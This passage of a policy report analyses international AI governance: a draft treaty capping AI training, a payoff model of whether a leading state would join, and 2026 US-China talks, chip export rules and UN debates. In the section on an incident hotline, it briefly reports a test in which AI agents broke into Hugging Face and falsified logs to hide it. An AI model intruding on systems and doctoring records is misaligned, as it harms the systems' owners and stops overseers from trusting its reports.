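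Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size, heat and demand for electricity. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, but that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

New chips would be easier to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI. Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

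### A council of two

The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, which could later admit others. The Council would act only by consensus, and any Council member could veto the technical body's decisions. Amendments would take effect once the Council agreed to them.

No coalition of followers could therefore outvote the United States, a risk that had worried Reagan about the seabed treaty. Senators might still object, because the text would let an American representative accept an amendment without asking for their consent again. Other countries would have much more to object to. Countries such as France and India would have to open their data centres to American and Chinese inspectors, but could only recommend amendments, which the Council could ignore.

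Countries that stayed out would lose most of their access to hardware. The technical body would normally refuse sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to them, and sales of other advanced chips would need its authorisation. Non-members could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centres. If any country, inside or outside the treaty, seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

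These penalties go much further than the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. But threats of force would work much better against small countries than against nuclear powers.

### What members would share

This draft contains no promise comparable to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, which offered members the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. Its terms on access are scattered among articles on other subjects.

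| Technology | Rule in the draft | Place on the scale of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Existing AI models | Members may keep running them on monitored chips | Access to products |
| AI chips | The technical body normally approves sales between members | Access to products, if a company will sell |
| Chip-making equipment | The Executive Council must agree to each sale | Access to products, subject to a veto |
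| Models that another member trained | No access during the treaty's safety tests unless the owner grants it | Mutually agreed terms |
| Prohibited research | Members must not share it | None; the treaty forbids transfer |
| Code and data for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers must show them to the technical body | Close to mandatory transfer |

Chip-making equipment gets stricter treatment because it stays useful for longer. AI chips typically last only a few years, but a factory can keep producing them for many years. A country could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

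The favourable rule on chips gives followers less than it appears to, because it requires the technical body to approve sales but does not require anyone to sell. The United States could apparently keep its export controls on China and still comply. China would probably demand an end to those controls before signing, which would make access to chips the most valuable sharing term in the negotiations.

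The disclosure rule in the last row could reveal more than its drafters intended. Developers would show their code and data under supervision, with safeguards against copying. But another article requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. The draft does not specify which rule prevails. If the sharing requirement does, China could receive American training code without its owner's consent. The damage would be limited because these runs could use only approved techniques, but code for a medium-sized model may still reveal methods that a company uses elsewhere.

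The leading country would lose far more from the treaty's limits than from sharing technology. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". American companies could no longer train successors to their best products, and investors in new data centres would lose much of their expected returns.

In one respect, though, the treaty would protect the American lead. Companies could keep using models they had trained before it took effect, and nobody else could lawfully train a rival from scratch. Countries that are behind would be giving up their best way of catching up, as the non-nuclear states did in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would have good reason to demand guaranteed access to American models in return, which the draft does not offer.

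### Would a leader join?

In *Part III* of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) offer a simple way to think about this decision. The guarantees are tamper-resistant processors that would sit beside AI chips and either prove what the chips had done or stop them from breaking agreed rules. Aarne and Petrie use a model with four terms to examine when such an agreement between two rival powers would hold.

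- U(C) is the value of cooperating under the agreement. The authors set it at 1 for both sides.
- U(W) is the value of winning an AI race without a catastrophe. If it is 2, winning is worth twice as much as cooperating.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, which is worth 0.
- P(W | D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to defect, meaning that it secretly breaks the agreement. Losing is also worth 0.

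A state does better by keeping to the agreement if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

The left-hand side is what it can expect from racing. The same reasoning applies to the decision to join, except that the two parties now start from different positions. For the leader, P(W | D) becomes its chance of winning without an agreement.

As an example, Aarne and Petrie suggest that U(W) is at most 1.5 and P(doom) at least 10 per cent. They add that even a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning might join, but they don't work out the result. With their example values it is

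1.5 × (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 1.08.

This is more than 1, so the leader would stay out. The table gives the leader's expected value from racing under other assumptions.

| P(doom) | Winning is worth 1.5 | Winning is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 1.14: stays out | 1.52: stays out |
| 10 per cent | 1.08: stays out | 1.44: stays out |
| 20 per cent | 0.96: joins | 1.28: stays out |
| 40 per cent | 0.72: joins | 0.96: joins |

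The leader changes its mind when P(doom) reaches about 17 per cent if winning is worth 1.5, or 37.5 per cent if winning is worth 2.

The paper also calculates how high P(doom) must be before cooperation is the better choice even for a state certain to win. It gives this threshold as 1 ÷ U(W), where U(W) is the value of winning, but its inequality gives 1 − 1 ÷ U(W). When winning is worth 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 per cent, not 67, so the model supports cooperation more strongly than the paper claims.

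Aarne and Petrie base their estimate of P(doom) on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, half of whom gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise the figure to 10 per cent because the respondents allowed for the chance that governments would cooperate, and probably left out lesser catastrophes such as a war between great powers. Their figure for U(W) is a compromise. A state that cared little about gaining more than it has would put it near 1, and one that valued resources in proportion to quantity would put it between 2 and 10.

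The result depends most on the assumption that cooperation is worth 1 to both sides, which the authors admit describes a very equal agreement. A leader gives up an advantage when it accepts equality, so it may value the agreement less than its rival does. At a 20 per cent risk, a leader that valued cooperation at 0.95 would refuse, because racing is worth 0.96. At a 10 per cent risk, a leader that valued it at 1.1 would accept. No government could estimate its own values precisely enough to detect differences this small.

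The model also treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, and the authors concede that states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. Suppose losing is worth 0.3. At a 20 per cent risk, racing is then worth

0.8 × (0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 1.008,

and the leader stays out after all. A leader far enough ahead could also slow down and make its own AI safer, which the model leaves out.

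The 80 per cent figure is just as uncertain, because nobody knows how likely the United States is to win with a lead of six to nine months.

### What sharing costs the leader and what it buys

When the risk is 20 per cent and winning is worth 1.5, the leader gains only 0.04 by joining rather than racing. It would refuse to join if a duty to share reduced the value of joining by more than that. The follower has a 20 per cent chance of winning, so it can expect 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.24 from racing. It gains 0.76 by joining and could therefore make much larger concessions.

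Aarne and Petrie suggest that a follower could offer concessions if the leader found equal terms unattractive. At a 10 per cent risk, the concessions would need to be worth just over 0.08 to the leader. China could give American inspectors more access than its own inspectors received, accept a lower limit on its stock of chips, or agree to restrain its chip industry. Each concession would protect the United States if the treaty collapsed, which is also why Beijing would find it hard to accept.

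In this model, a rival would join without receiving any technology because it expects to lose the race. But countries with no prospect of building frontier AI can stay out and benefit from American and Chinese restraint without accepting inspectors. If enough stay out, a company or government may move its chips to one of them and break the treaty from there.

Sharing can then leave the leader better off. Suppose that without sharing there is a 10 per cent chance that a non-member makes the treaty worthless. The treaty is then worth 0.90 to the leader, less than the 0.96 it expects from racing. If sharing reduces the treaty's value to the leader by 0.03 but brings every country in, the treaty is worth 0.97 and the leader joins. The numbers are invented, but the first Bush administration reasoned the same way when it agreed to pay into the ozone fund.

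In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Claire Dennis and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, examine the usual reasons for sharing. One is to promote economic growth in poorer countries, and another is to give countries more control over their own technological future. The only reason that appeals directly to a leading AI state's own interests is that sharing can serve its foreign policy, for instance by winning partners for rules on AI.

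The options considered include sharing computing power and data, widening access to AI systems and distributing some of the money AI earns. A leader should prefer to offer money or access, because it can stop providing either if a member breaks the rules.

Followers could also appeal to fairness. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that people can have a human right to a technology when they need it to secure essentials such as health or food. But they think AI is not yet important enough for this right to apply widely. For now, then, a follower would do better to bargain than to claim a right.

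Voting rules would determine how much followers could demand after the treaty took effect. Aarne and Petrie describe chips whose rules expire, perhaps every three months, unless the participating powers sign new ones. If a large majority could write the chips' rules and the leader had no veto, the others could threaten to restrict the leader's chips until it shared its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto for this reason.

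A veto can also help followers. If every major power had to approve each renewal, any of them could threaten to let all the chips lock down unless it received a larger share of the benefits. The proposal would prevent this by letting some of the powers extend the existing rules when they could not all agree on new ones. The United States would probably insist on such a provision.

### How a leader would want the treaty to end

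Scher and colleagues give their treaty no end date. A member could leave if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The United States would therefore leave with much less than it had when it joined, although it is hard to see who could make it comply. A former member would still face sabotage or attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres.

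Finke considers a similar limit on computing power but focuses mainly on when to relax it. He judges each possible condition for relaxing it by whether it tracks the real danger, whether members can tell that someone has met it, how much freedom it leaves them, and whether earlier treaties used it successfully.

A right to withdraw after extraordinary events leaves members the most freedom, but it is a poor measure of whether AI has become safe. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but companies can spend the last months preparing to race. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness for AI would track the danger best, though experts disagree about how much progress is enough. Members could also keep the limits in place until they had set up a single global AI project. Any country that the project needed could then prolong the limits by refusing to take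 part.

A leading state that mainly wanted to keep its freedom to act would choose a fixed end date and an easy right to leave. The United States would have another reason to choose these terms if it still had far more computing power than China, because it could move fastest once the limit ended. A state that mainly feared the technology would prefer to keep the limit until there was progress on safety, even if nobody could say when that would come.

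Finke thinks a larger lead would let negotiators choose conditions that closely match the danger, even if these were harder to verify or had less precedent, provided the leader's main concern was safety. He does not analyze the case of a small lead. But a leader only months ahead would have reason to want a condition its rival could not dispute, since a long argument over whether AI was safe could use up the time the leader needed to respond to cheating.

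He recommends a compromise in which the limits would last five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing them. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Everyone, including the leader, would know that the leader could leave the treaty without breaking its word.

If the treaty made it easy to leave, followers would trust the leader less. Finke notes that the United States used an extraordinary-events clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet missile defences for thirty years. China would have to assume that a future American president might do the same with an AI treaty.

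### The case against any binding limit

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the United States should refuse all binding limits on its AI industry. They wrote ten months before MIRI published its draft treaty, but most of their objections apply to the draft.

Critics of such a treaty argue that the United States has the most to lose because it leads, and that its rivals would use any pause to catch up with or overtake it. Nuclear treaties had a clear purpose and covered materials that were rare and hard to move, whereas governments do not agree on what safe AI is, and the cost of training AI is changing rapidly. To check compliance, inspectors would need access to models, data and code, which companies have been unwilling to give even to the first government AI safety institutes. The critics' main objection is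 that states cheat when their security is at stake, and that agreements of this kind will never bind illiberal states.

If they are right about cheating, the treaty would constrain the United States more than China. American employees, journalists and courts would probably expose an American violation, while China could punish anyone who revealed a Chinese one. The United States would lose time without being sure that China was losing any. A promise to share technology would make this worse, because a cheating rival could use what it received.

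History gives this argument some support. Boris Yeltsin admitted as Russia's president that Moscow had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. But treaties do sometimes bind illiberal states. The Soviet Union signed the START treaty with the United States in 1991, and both sides then made deep cuts to their long-range nuclear weapons, while inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Whether a state cheats seems to depend heavily on whether it expects to be caught.

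Scher and colleagues do not respond to the article by name, but their draft answers several of its objections. Members would not have to agree on what makes AI safe, because the limits are set as numbers of calculations. They would not have to trust one another, because the United States and China would each use their own intelligence agencies, as well as the technical body, to check compliance. Advanced chips, like nuclear materials, also come from few suppliers.

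This answer is convincing on definitions and large data centres, but less so on research. The paper acknowledges that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, which foreign intelligence could easily miss. The draft treaty offers whistleblowers asylum and legal protection, but a Chinese researcher would still take an enormous risk by coming forward.

The research ban also strengthens McBride and Thierer's objection that limits on AI could restrict speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. A rule against publishing or teaching certain research is much more open to that challenge than a limit on computing power. The drafters cite US secrecy laws on nuclear weapons as a precedent, but concede that the courts have never settled whether those laws are constitutional when private citizens produce the information. In 1979 the government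 sued to stop a magazine from printing the principle of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

The two sides' disagreement over the American lead is mainly about risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so they want China bound as well. They accept that the United States would give up its lead, but they think winning a race to superintelligence would be worthless if nobody could control it. McBride and Thierer regard such fears as largely speculative. If P(doom) is zero, the leader in the earlier calculation expects a payoff of 1.2 from racing and should refuse the treaty.

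The drafters concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines between officials, advance notice of large training runs and confidential yearly reports on the most dangerous systems. The reports would leave out model weights and algorithms, so neither country would have to share the technology its companies most want to protect.

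## What the United States and China have accepted on AI

By late 2026 the United States had signed one binding treaty on AI, which neither limits how powerful a model can be nor requires anyone to share one. It had also agreed with China to keep talking and to warn of serious accidents. Each government still decided under its own laws which foreigners could have its technology.

### The Council of Europe convention

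The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In May 2024 its foreign ministers adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first legally binding treaty on the subject. The European Union and 11 non-member states, including the United States, helped negotiate it, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. China did not take part. States that join must make sure AI systems respect human rights and do not undermine democratic institutions.

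The main dispute was over whether to cover private companies. Early drafts treated governments and companies alike. The United States wanted the duties to bind only public bodies, with each state free to extend them to companies, and Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan tended to agree. The European Commission wanted companies covered, as they are under the EU's AI Act. In the final text, the full duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a state only has to "address" the risks. It can apply the convention's rules to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it declares its choice when it joins.

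The convention puts the duty to manage AI risks on states, and a government that wanted to do very little could probably meet it by pointing to laws it already had. SUD.UA's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian report, overstates the convention's reach when it describes businesses as obliged to manage the risks themselves or provide equivalent protection.

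The same group of countries also pressed for a broad exemption for national security. EU governments had little reason to resist, because they had secured one for themselves in the AI Act. A state does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although it must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes most research and development on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could affect people's rights.

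The convention would therefore barely affect a company training a frontier model, because training mostly counts as research, the company is private, and any military customer is exempt. The convention also contains no duty to transfer technology, pay for it or give anyone access to it. Its members exchange "relevant and useful" information about how AI affects rights and democracy, and it encourages them to help other states meet its standards. American acceptance of the convention is weak evidence about how the United States would respond to limits or sharing terms, because its negotiators had removed most of what could have burdened American companies.

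The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη* also lists Japan and Canada among the signatories. When North Macedonia signed, its justice minister especially welcomed the freedom to adapt the measures to national law, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

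Ratification has been slower. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The European Parliament backed EU membership by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but EU governments still had to give final approval, as SUD.UA notes. North Macedonia had yet to check its own laws against the text.

Joe Biden's administration signed for the United States, and Donald Trump is very unlikely to seek ratification. In November 2026 he told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

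### From Beijing to Washington

Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. He and Xi Jinping discussed AI at all three of their meetings in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little more followed until the Beijing summit, where the two presidents agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as a Chinese spokesman confirmed in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the administration on these talks, said the aim was to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups. Both governments can support that aim without giving each other any technology.

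The two sides disagreed about why they were holding talks. Bessent said that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race (Asia Times, 2026). Each side told its own public that the other needed the talks more, and there is little evidence for either explanation.

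The presidents had also set up a Board of Trade in May, which deals with "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* interprets the phrase to mean that the board will exclude advanced chips, AI and export controls. If so, the two countries cannot use the board to exchange American chips for Chinese farm purchases or for limits on Chinese AI.

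The first round of the AI dialogue took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi arrived in Washington a few days later, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. The announcement, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), also included a separate channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI in general, not specifically for machines that outthink humans.

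*Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports the same two decisions and the same month for the next round. It uses the term "artificial intelligence" throughout, although the White House said both leaders had agreed on Trump's term. The difference is trivial in itself, but it is an early sign that the two governments will describe even a simple agreement differently.

### What a hotline would have to reveal

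A leading AI state gives up very little by agreeing to an incident channel, because neither side has to stop building anything and each decides when to call. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the announcement also left open which incidents would count and what each government would have to tell the other.

VOA, the American state broadcaster, asked several specialists how it might work. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. During a test in July 2026, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on incidents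 that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Triolo's account implies three steps. Each government first needs a law or rule that requires its companies to report serious incidents to it. The two must then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Finally, each needs technical staff who can understand the message. China is better placed for the first step because its network operators already have to report major cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, within an hour in the worst cases. California passed a law in 2025 that requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but those reports go to the state's emergency office, not to Washington.

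To help the other side stop a runaway agent, a government would have to explain what the agent can do and perhaps how it escaped, which may expose a company's methods and security weaknesses. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect such information. Both governments will be tempted to delay warnings and limit what they disclose, particularly the one whose country has the stronger models.

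### "When you're leading, you don't open it up"

Trump told reporters on 26 September, as Xi flew home, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the American lead was at least a year or a year and a half, and that some people said two years. He also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

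His estimate is well above the six to nine months that most measurements give. It may include unreleased models, or it may be a boast. If he believes it, though, it matters for the same reason as Leslie Groves's 1946 prediction of a 20-year atomic monopoly. A president who expects a long lead sees less reason to trade part of it for a rival's promise.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. VOA reports his view that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That makes limits hard to negotiate, because the United States wants to keep its lead and China doesn't want to make that lead permanent.

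In November Bessent went a little further than Trump had. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik.

This would be a real form of sharing, and it would suit a country that is ahead in AI, because knowing how to test whether a model will help someone make a pathogen, or will deceive its supervisors, does not by itself make the model more capable. The United States also benefits if Chinese developers test properly, since a dangerous Chinese model could harm Americans. Tests of a model's ability to attack computer networks are more sensitive, because a good one contains a fair amount of knowledge about attacking them and could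 also be used as training material. The two governments could start by sharing general methods and keep their test questions private.

### Shenzhen

The third meeting took place on 19 November at the APEC summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. He called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

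The Chinese accounts are vaguer. Global Times (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, but the article does not mention a military pledge. According to EconoTimes, the foreign ministry's account says Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence but describes no specific safety mechanism.

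Bessent may have described a private conversation accurately, since Xi had accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons two years earlier. But only one government has made the claim, and nobody has said what counts as a major operation, whether a commander who approves a plan is "involved" in every strike that follows, or how either side would know that the other was keeping its word. The United States would also have had little to change, since a 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, already required people to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons.

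| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue, next exchange by November | Dialogue on AI, first round in September, next in November | Both governments announced it |
| Incident channel | A direct line for prompt warnings | A channel for AI-related incidents | Both announced it, without clear terms |
| Testing practices | Bessent expects an exchange | Xinhua and Global Times do not mention it | One side's expectation |
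| Humans in major military action | Both presidents agreed to it | Xi said AI must stay under human control | One side's claim |
| Chinese use of American chips abroad | Needs a licence above a threshold | Two ministries object | Binding under American law |

The first four rows appear to be based on separate statements and interviews, with no signed text that either side could hold the other to. Neither Bessent's nor Global Times's account of Shenzhen mentions a November round of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether that round took place on time.

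Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, notes that their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, so tariffs are likely to take up much of the time. The G20 itself may do little. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the American hosts had cut much of the substance from the agenda, according to people familiar with the preparations. Other governments will have less chance to discuss AI there, as some had hoped to do.

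### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department released a rule that closed a gap in the earlier controls and made it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips anywhere in the world.

Those controls stopped companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced chips, but did not clearly stop them from renting time on such chips elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes, and data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. BIS is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.

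Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. The rule also covers Macau and all countries under American arms embargoes.

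A chip's processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it counts for 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800 units. The limit therefore works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

close to the figure of 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

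That is enough to run a model for many users but far too little to train a leading one. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train on a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The same run would take about five months on 760 chips, and by 2026 frontier developers were using far more computing power. A company could rent from several unconnected data centres and stay under the limit at each. This would help it serve customers but would not help much with a single training run, because the chips in a run have to work together.

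The rule also applies to people who never sell to China directly. A licence is required if a data centre's customer uses the chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain one. Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be passed on. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in all five countries.

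Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. The Montreal Protocol also threatened outsiders with trade restrictions, but any of them could join and take part in later decisions. Malaysia has no vote on American export rules, but its trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, much the kind of information a treaty inspector would want. The United States can get some of what a treaty would offer without accepting any duty in return, as Gruber's account of go-it-alone power predicts.

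WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats BIS's legal authority for the rule as open to question. The agency had previously advised that its controls did not cover selling computing power as a service, because the seller ships nothing to the user, and it had supported a bill in Congress to change that. BIS now says that such sales were already illegal under a 2023 rule, which will surprise many of the companies that made them.

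The administration was also divided. BIS announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual way for an agency to describe its own work. Bessent heads the Treasury, so the official who offered China an exchange of testing methods was also behind the new restrictions on chips. He seems to see no conflict between the two, and has argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because that is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

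### Selling the finished product

The United States still wants foreigners to use American AI. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. Almost a year later the H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy with a licence, but Bessent said there had been few orders.

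He attributed this to China's wish to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. Chinese buyers also have good reason to hesitate, because in April 2025 the United States stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and then allowed them again a few months later. A company that plans its data centres around American chips depends on Washington's export decisions, and Beijing has discouraged its companies from taking that risk. Access to products is the weakest form of sharing, and it is worth less to buyers after the United States has already withdrawn it once.

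The United States offers friendly countries better terms. An executive order of July 2025 created a programme to export packages of chips, data centres, models, software and security, which the administration calls the full American AI stack. Groups of American companies propose the packages, and the government can support them with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The programme's stated aims are to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' reliance on technology from America's adversaries. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips if it met security and reporting requirements.

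Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace used similar bilateral deals, but it also trained foreign engineers and published scientific methods. The export programme mainly sells finished goods. Customers can run American models and may learn a lot from using them, but nobody has to teach them how to train a model, and they have no say in what the developers build next.

Washington can change the terms of licences quickly, which is another advantage over a treaty. The November rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system that had sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. The government never enforced that system, which formally existed for less than two years. This flexibility is a serious defect for a country that wants to plan. A treaty that guaranteed access would be worth much more to such a country than the same access by licence, but the United States would also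 give up more by granting it.

### What China proposes

China describes the problem as one of access. In October 2023 Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed technological monopolies and called for more help for developing countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. As China presented it, the organisation would coordinate rules and technical standards and help poorer countries build their own AI capacity. The proposal did not include data centre inspections or a limit on training.

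Xi made a similar case in Shanghai in July 2026, calling for shared governance rules and technical standards. At the same conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, according to Asia Times. After the Washington summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI and called the dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

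These positions make sense for a country that is behind in AI. American chip controls hurt China more than anyone, so a rule against monopolies would help it most. Most states in the United Nations are also behind, and they have more to gain from Chinese promises of training and cheap technology than from American export licences. Although these promises serve China's interests, a country without any advanced laboratory could still get real benefits from engineers, data centres and models adapted to its languages, and it may care little about China's reasons.

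Open-weight models are China's most substantial contribution so far. Anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it, whatever Beijing decides later, so it is much harder to withdraw than an American company's online service. But Chinese developers release models voluntarily, can stop doing so, and usually keep their training data private. Alibaba, one of the most generous, did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. Giving away models helps a company win users when customers think a rival's product is better, so the incentive may weaken if Chinese models become the best.

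Like the United States, China shows no interest in slowing or stopping AI development. A government plan from August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. China's calls for human control concern how people use AI, and a country can require a person to approve an AI system's decisions while training the next system as fast as possible. A halt would also keep China behind the United States, for the same reasons that MIRI's draft treaty would. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators expect further American restrictions to speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency.

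### The argument at the United Nations

For a time, the two countries supported each other's UN resolutions on AI. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote, and China co-sponsored it. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries, which the United States co-sponsored. Neither resolution is binding or requires companies to hand over technology.

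In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on governing it, both limited to non-military uses. A month later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. China and most American allies voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

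The panel can only assess evidence and write reports, yet the Trump administration opposed it. This showed that the administration objects to any international body having authority over AI, even scientific authority, as well as to limits and transfer clauses. Rewording a treaty would not meet that objection, much as deleting the seabed transfer clause did not satisfy senators who rejected the principle that the seabed is the common heritage of mankind.

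China's vote is less informative than it looks, because the panel it supported cannot inspect anything. Beijing sided with the majority without giving anything up. A proposal for China to reveal or give up something of its own would be a better test.

### Would China share where it leads?

China has restricted exports in some industries it leads, much as the United States does with chips. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that go into magnets for motors, wind turbines and weapons. In December 2023 it banned the export of several technologies for processing them. In 2025 it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of the metals themselves, and the White House was still trying to restore normal supplies at the September 2026 summit, according to CBS News. China also put advanced methods of making battery materials on its list of restricted technologies in 2025.

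China objects to technological monopolies, but it has blocked at least one foreign purchase of AI technology it wanted to keep. TAG24 reports that Beijing stopped Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders. If Chinese models overtook American ones, China would probably argue that sharing should be voluntary, and the United States might become more supportive of capacity-building.

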